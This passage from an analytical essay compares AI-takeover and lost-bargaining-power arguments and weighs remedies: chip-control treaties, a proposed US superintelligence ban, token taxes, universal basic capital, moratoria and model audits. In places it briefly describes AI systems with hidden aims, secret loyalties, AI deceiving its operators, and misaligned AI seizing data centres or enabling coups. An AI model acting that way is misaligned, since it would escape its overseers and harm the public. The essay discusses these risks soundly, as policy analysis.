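Supporters of the takeover argument should therefore say in advance which results would lower their estimates of the risk, because otherwise they can count an AI's bad behaviour as evidence and dismiss its good behaviour as pretence.

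The bargaining-power argument has a similar problem, because its supporters can explain continued prosperity as an early stage of the decline. The employment evidence would begin to count against the argument if the gap for young workers closed while AI kept improving, or if employers created enough new jobs of kinds AI could not do. Rising wages alone would not count against it, since Kulveit and colleagues expect wages to rise before they collapse.

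A better test would compare similar democracies in which AI had replaced very different amounts of work. If politicians in the more automated ones followed public opinion just as closely, and people's incomes and public services held up, the claim that rights depend on leverage would look much weaker. The comparison would have to run for many years, because history suggests that laws and habits might protect people for a while. It would also have to include countries that had automated their police and armies, which no country has yet done on a large scale.

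## What each view asks of governments, and where the remedies conflict

Governments cannot wait for researchers to settle the dispute, because some remedies would work only if adopted early. People who fear a takeover want to stop companies from building the strongest AI systems, or at least tightly control them, while those who fear the loss of bargaining power want to spread the gains from AI and keep governments dependent on their citizens. Some measures would serve both aims, but others would reduce one danger and increase the other.

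### Banning the strongest systems

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty that would stop anyone from building more capable AI, mainly by controlling chips. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips. A few companies make nearly all of them, and the data centres that house them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Owners would have to keep their chips where inspectors from several countries could monitor them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest letting people keep no more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. If a country built a large secret data centre and ignored every warning, the others would have to be willing to destroy it.

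The limit is so low because nobody knows how many chips a dangerous system needs, and the number falls as training methods improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a system takes 100,000 chips today and that better methods halve the number every year. It would take about 100 chips after ten years and six after fourteen, which anyone could own without inspection. Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban the publication of research that makes AI more efficient, because inspectors would otherwise have to search smaller and smaller buildings.

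Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed something similar in American law. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on other advanced AI development until a regulator has set safety rules, and an effort to reach international agreements. The regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that the penalties would be on a par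 with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

How much the ban would cover depends on its definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar give two in their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The first is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than outperforming the best humans at virtually everything, and some existing systems may already meet it. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with roughly human-level abilities. The second definition is AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

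Neither definition mentions the AI's aims, so the ban would cover an obedient system that could carry out a coup for its owner as well as a misaligned one. The first definition would also stop companies from building AI that could replace most office workers. Read literally, the bill would therefore protect much of people's bargaining power, but it would also give up many of the benefits of AI. A narrower definition would give up fewer of those benefits, but it would let companies replace most workers with AI that was not quite superintelligent.

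### Taxing AI before people lose their leverage

Someone who expects companies to keep building AI will want governments to share out the proceeds. Butterick's June 2026 essay *Extinction-level capitalism* notes that the US government got 48% of its revenue from income taxes in 2023 and another 36% from payroll taxes. If AI caused 30% unemployment, revenue would fall just as more people needed help.

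Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax" to replace some of this money. Tokens are the pieces of text, often whole words or parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. AI companies already charge many customers by the token, so a government could add a tax to the bill:

1. Someone in Greece uses an AI service that runs in an American data centre.
2. The cloud company that owns the computers records how many tokens the service used.
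3. The AI company works out the bill and adds the tax. At a rate of 10%, a bill of $1 brings in 10 cents.
4. The money goes to the Greek government, because the customer is in Greece.

A token tax is harder to avoid than an ordinary tax on profits, because an AI company can move its patents and software on paper to a country with lower taxes but can't move its Greek customers. A token tax would also bring money to countries with no large AI companies of their own.

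AI companies would have a reason to report fewer tokens than they sold. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud company check the reports against its own records first. If that failed, the AI company would owe a standard tax based on the average use of that kind of model, much as Norway has taxed oil at official "norm" prices. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model itself. The first two methods don't work reliably yet, so for now a government would have to rely on the third, which companies would resist because it could expose their trade secrets.

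Companies could also avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own chips. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such companies. Yudkowsky and Soares would need a very similar register to enforce their treaty.

A more serious weakness is that the tax would apply only to final consumers. Irwin and colleagues exempt AI that one business sells to another, because taxing it could discourage investment. But that exemption would cover a company that buys AI to replace its accountants. The tax would raise money from the automated economy without making that replacement more expensive, although Irwin and colleagues present taxes of this kind as a way to remove the incentive to choose AI over people.

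Smaller countries might struggle to introduce the tax. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs, so Irwin and colleagues recommend that groups of countries act together. They want the law passed before governments stop needing their citizens, but suggest that it could take effect only once AI companies' profits had become enormous. An existing law may be harder to defeat than a proposed one, but a later government could still repeal it.

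A token tax, like oil revenue, would replace people's income but not their bargaining power. It would leave them slightly more leverage than an oil royalty does, because the government earns more when its people can afford to use AI. But if their only income came from the government, it would be collecting its own money back.

### Giving everyone a share of the machines

Another approach is universal basic capital, which gives every person a stake in productive assets such as data centres and robots. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare many policies and conclude that only those that share out the income from capital, including universal basic capital, would lastingly reduce inequality under full automation.

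Their reasoning starts from what production needs:

output = F(machines, G(human thought, AI))

Production needs machines to do the physical work and people or AI to direct them. As long as AI is a tool that needs human direction, people's thinking remains scarce and they earn a large share of income for it. Once AI can provide all the direction itself, direction is no longer scarce, because AI can be copied easily. The scarce input is then chips and robots, whose share of income rises towards 100%, and help that reaches people through their wages becomes useless.

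Suppose an economy has ten people who all earn the same wage, and one of them also owns all the machines.

| Situation | Total income | Each of the nine others | The owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation, with 60% going to wages | 100 | 6 | 46 |
| Full automation, with no new policy | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Full automation, with a fifth of the machines shared equally | 1,000 | 20 | 820 |

In the last row, everyone is more than three times as rich as before, but the owner gets 41 times as much as anyone else, up from about eight times at the start. People would have avoided absolute disempowerment but not relative disempowerment.

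Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite figures for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. They expect ownership of AI to be even more concentrated. A country without AI companies also could not easily give its citizens shares in machines that foreigners own.

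A basic income funded by taxes on capital could give people as much money as shares would. But shares are property, which a government might find harder to cancel than a payment. Shares could also carry votes, though a fund that paid people only dividends would give them no say in what the companies did.

Who hands out the money also matters. Butterick expects AI companies to offer benefits directly to the public, as factory owners once did in company towns. An American who criticises the government can still collect unemployment pay, because the constitution protects free speech against the state, but a company could cut off its critics. An AI executive reportedly proposed to the president that the government own part of the industry. Butterick is wary of this too, because a government that profits from AI companies may not want to regulate them. Butterick prefers to tax the companies, but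 a government that depends on their taxes has a similar conflict of interest.

All this assumes that AI systems obey their owners. Growiec and colleagues draw their conclusion for AI that is aligned with human interests, and mention that unaligned AI might control the gains itself. Shares in a company whose AI has seized its data centres would be worth nothing, so shared ownership also depends on solving the alignment problem behind the takeover argument.

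### Why a ban conflicts with wide access

People who worry about concentrated power often want many people to have strong AI. Developers can widen access by publishing a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Tyler Cowen's hope that rival AI owners would keep one another in check relies on such access. But a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. Wide access also makes a token tax harder to collect, so the remedies for lost bargaining power can conflict with one another as well.

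Some people therefore defend a degree of concentration. They argue that superintelligent AI could make it cheap to design weapons able to kill most of humanity, and that people could not defend themselves against every such weapon. Threats of retaliation may restrain a handful of nuclear states, but not thousands of groups, some of which would want to use the weapons. Governments could try to control the ingredients instead, but monitoring every biology laboratory in the world might take more surveillance than controlling the AI. On this view, somebody has to stop most people from having the strongest systems, which will require a great deal of power.

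An authority with that much power might keep it through one of the routes to an AI-enabled coup. The risk would be greatest if the authority enforced the rules with superintelligent AI that nobody else could have. A ban that applied to everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would carry less of this risk, because the inspectors and soldiers who enforced it would be human and could refuse an illegal order. But the ban would still require intrusive surveillance, and a powerful state could use inspections to hold back its rivals while secretly continuing its own research.

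The case for concentration also depends on attack remaining easier than defence. Otherwise, governments could give people access to stronger AI in stages as defences improved. Only a few organisations would still have the best systems for a time, so someone would have to prevent abuse during that period.

A possible compromise is to keep the strongest AI systems in a few guarded places but widen political control over them. For example, a legislature could vote on what the systems should do, and every citizen could own a share of the profits. This is more promising than either extreme because the public would have a say in how AI is used without possessing the AI itself. But it would work only if the people running the computers could not secretly change the systems' instructions.

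Less worried defenders of concentrated power reply that giving everyone a decent life would cost so little that even a sole ruler with a little goodwill would do it. But if the ruler turned out to have no goodwill, nobody could replace them.

### Measures that would help against both dangers

Both sides have reasons to want more transparency inside AI companies. An auditor who searches a model for hidden aims could find either a goal its developers never intended or a secret loyalty that one of them put there. Judging by Anthropic's auditing experiment, outside inspectors would need access to the model's weights and training data. Governments could also require companies to report which models they use internally and who may instruct them.

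A 2025 US Senate bill, described in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. The programme would have to address loss of control and systems that deceive their operators, as well as major harm to civil liberties, economic competition and jobs. The department would have 90 days to start the programme and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent rules.

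A slower pace could also help by giving researchers more time to work on alignment, and voters more time to secure rights and ownership while employers still need them. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), that would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public. Those laws would have to include safety reviews, protections for workers and a right for communities to approve new sites, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would also restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

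A moratorium would let companies that already had data centres keep using them, while preventing new competitors from building their own. Existing companies could also keep developing more efficient methods. The moratorium would therefore provide more time, but it might leave fewer companies in charge of the industry.

Governments could also reserve certain jobs for people, especially in the police, the army and the courts. This would keep the state partly dependent on its citizens and make it harder for a misaligned AI to take control of weapons. But decisions would be slower and sometimes worse, and a government might abandon the rule if a rival gained an advantage by automating. The people in these jobs would need the time, skill and authority to reject an AI's recommendations.

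### The charge that takeover warnings are a distraction

Many critics think governments should not spend time on the risk of an AI takeover at all. In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (recounted in *Big bang, low bar*, a later paper on risk assessment). The journalist Branko Marcetic makes a similar argument in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). Marcetic thinks exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready.

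Other critics add that the warnings flatter the companies. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls them "criti-hype", a term coined by the scholar Lee Vinsel for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. On this view, a technology that could destroy humanity must be very powerful, and so worth an enormous investment. The danger also gives conscientious developers a reason to continue, since otherwise someone worse might get there first. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) makes the same complaint about technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

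Butterick also objects that the takeover argument draws attention to AI that malfunctions. Butterick calls this the "Skynet fallacy", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and compares extinction to a lightning strike and the slow loss of democracy to a cancer. That loss requires no malfunction. Butterick's example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which worked very well but was too expensive for small farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared.

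The journalist Garrison Lovely rejects the choice between present and future dangers. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book *Obsolete*, quotes its claim that both are "symptoms of the same underlying dynamics", namely competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. In Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), an extract from the book, Lovely describes how AI can weaken workers before it replaces any of them. Amazon workers have alleged that the company used software to monitor them and stifle union organising. If the allegation is true, this use of software harms workers now and is also an early step towards the loss of bargaining power, so a government that dealt with it would be addressing both dangers.

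Lovely favours the same main remedy as Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, Lovely writes that only stopping the attempt to build machines that can fully replace human labour would adequately avoid the dangers, and that even solving the alignment problem would not be enough. Leigh Phillips, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), also accepts both kinds of danger and wants unions and government regulation to confront them together.

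### Testing whether the warnings distract people

Researchers can test the claim that warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various risks.

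The warnings raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured this. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the warnings rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. People thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

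This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people have a fixed amount of worry and fear of extinction uses it up. But *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". The participants read a few headlines once and answered questions straight away. Critics also worry about how ministers, journalists and funders use their limited time and money, which the experiments did not measure. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

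Warnings of extinction may not be the best way to win support for a ban. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not led to lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that hearing about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health raises concern more. People who fear a takeover may therefore have a practical reason to campaign alongside people who fear for their jobs.

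### A warning can be self-serving and still be true

An AI executive who benefits from a warning may still be right, but governments have good reason to check the warning against evidence from people who don't benefit. Seymour accepts that the insiders who give these warnings are sincere, but argues separately that a language model has no goals of its own, any more than a thermostat does. If that were right, it would count against the takeover argument. But Yudkowsky and Soares define wanting by what a system does, so the lack of an inner life would not refute them.

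The critics have interests too. Butterick represents people who are suing AI companies, and Lovely has a book to sell. None of these interests is evidence about whether AI will erode democracy.

Motives matter more when governments choose between remedies. A company that warns of catastrophe might support safety rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow, and such rules would strengthen its position even if the danger were real. A worldwide ban on superintelligence, however, would end the project that the company's investors are paying for. Governments can therefore take a warning seriously and still ask who would gain power from the rule proposed with it.
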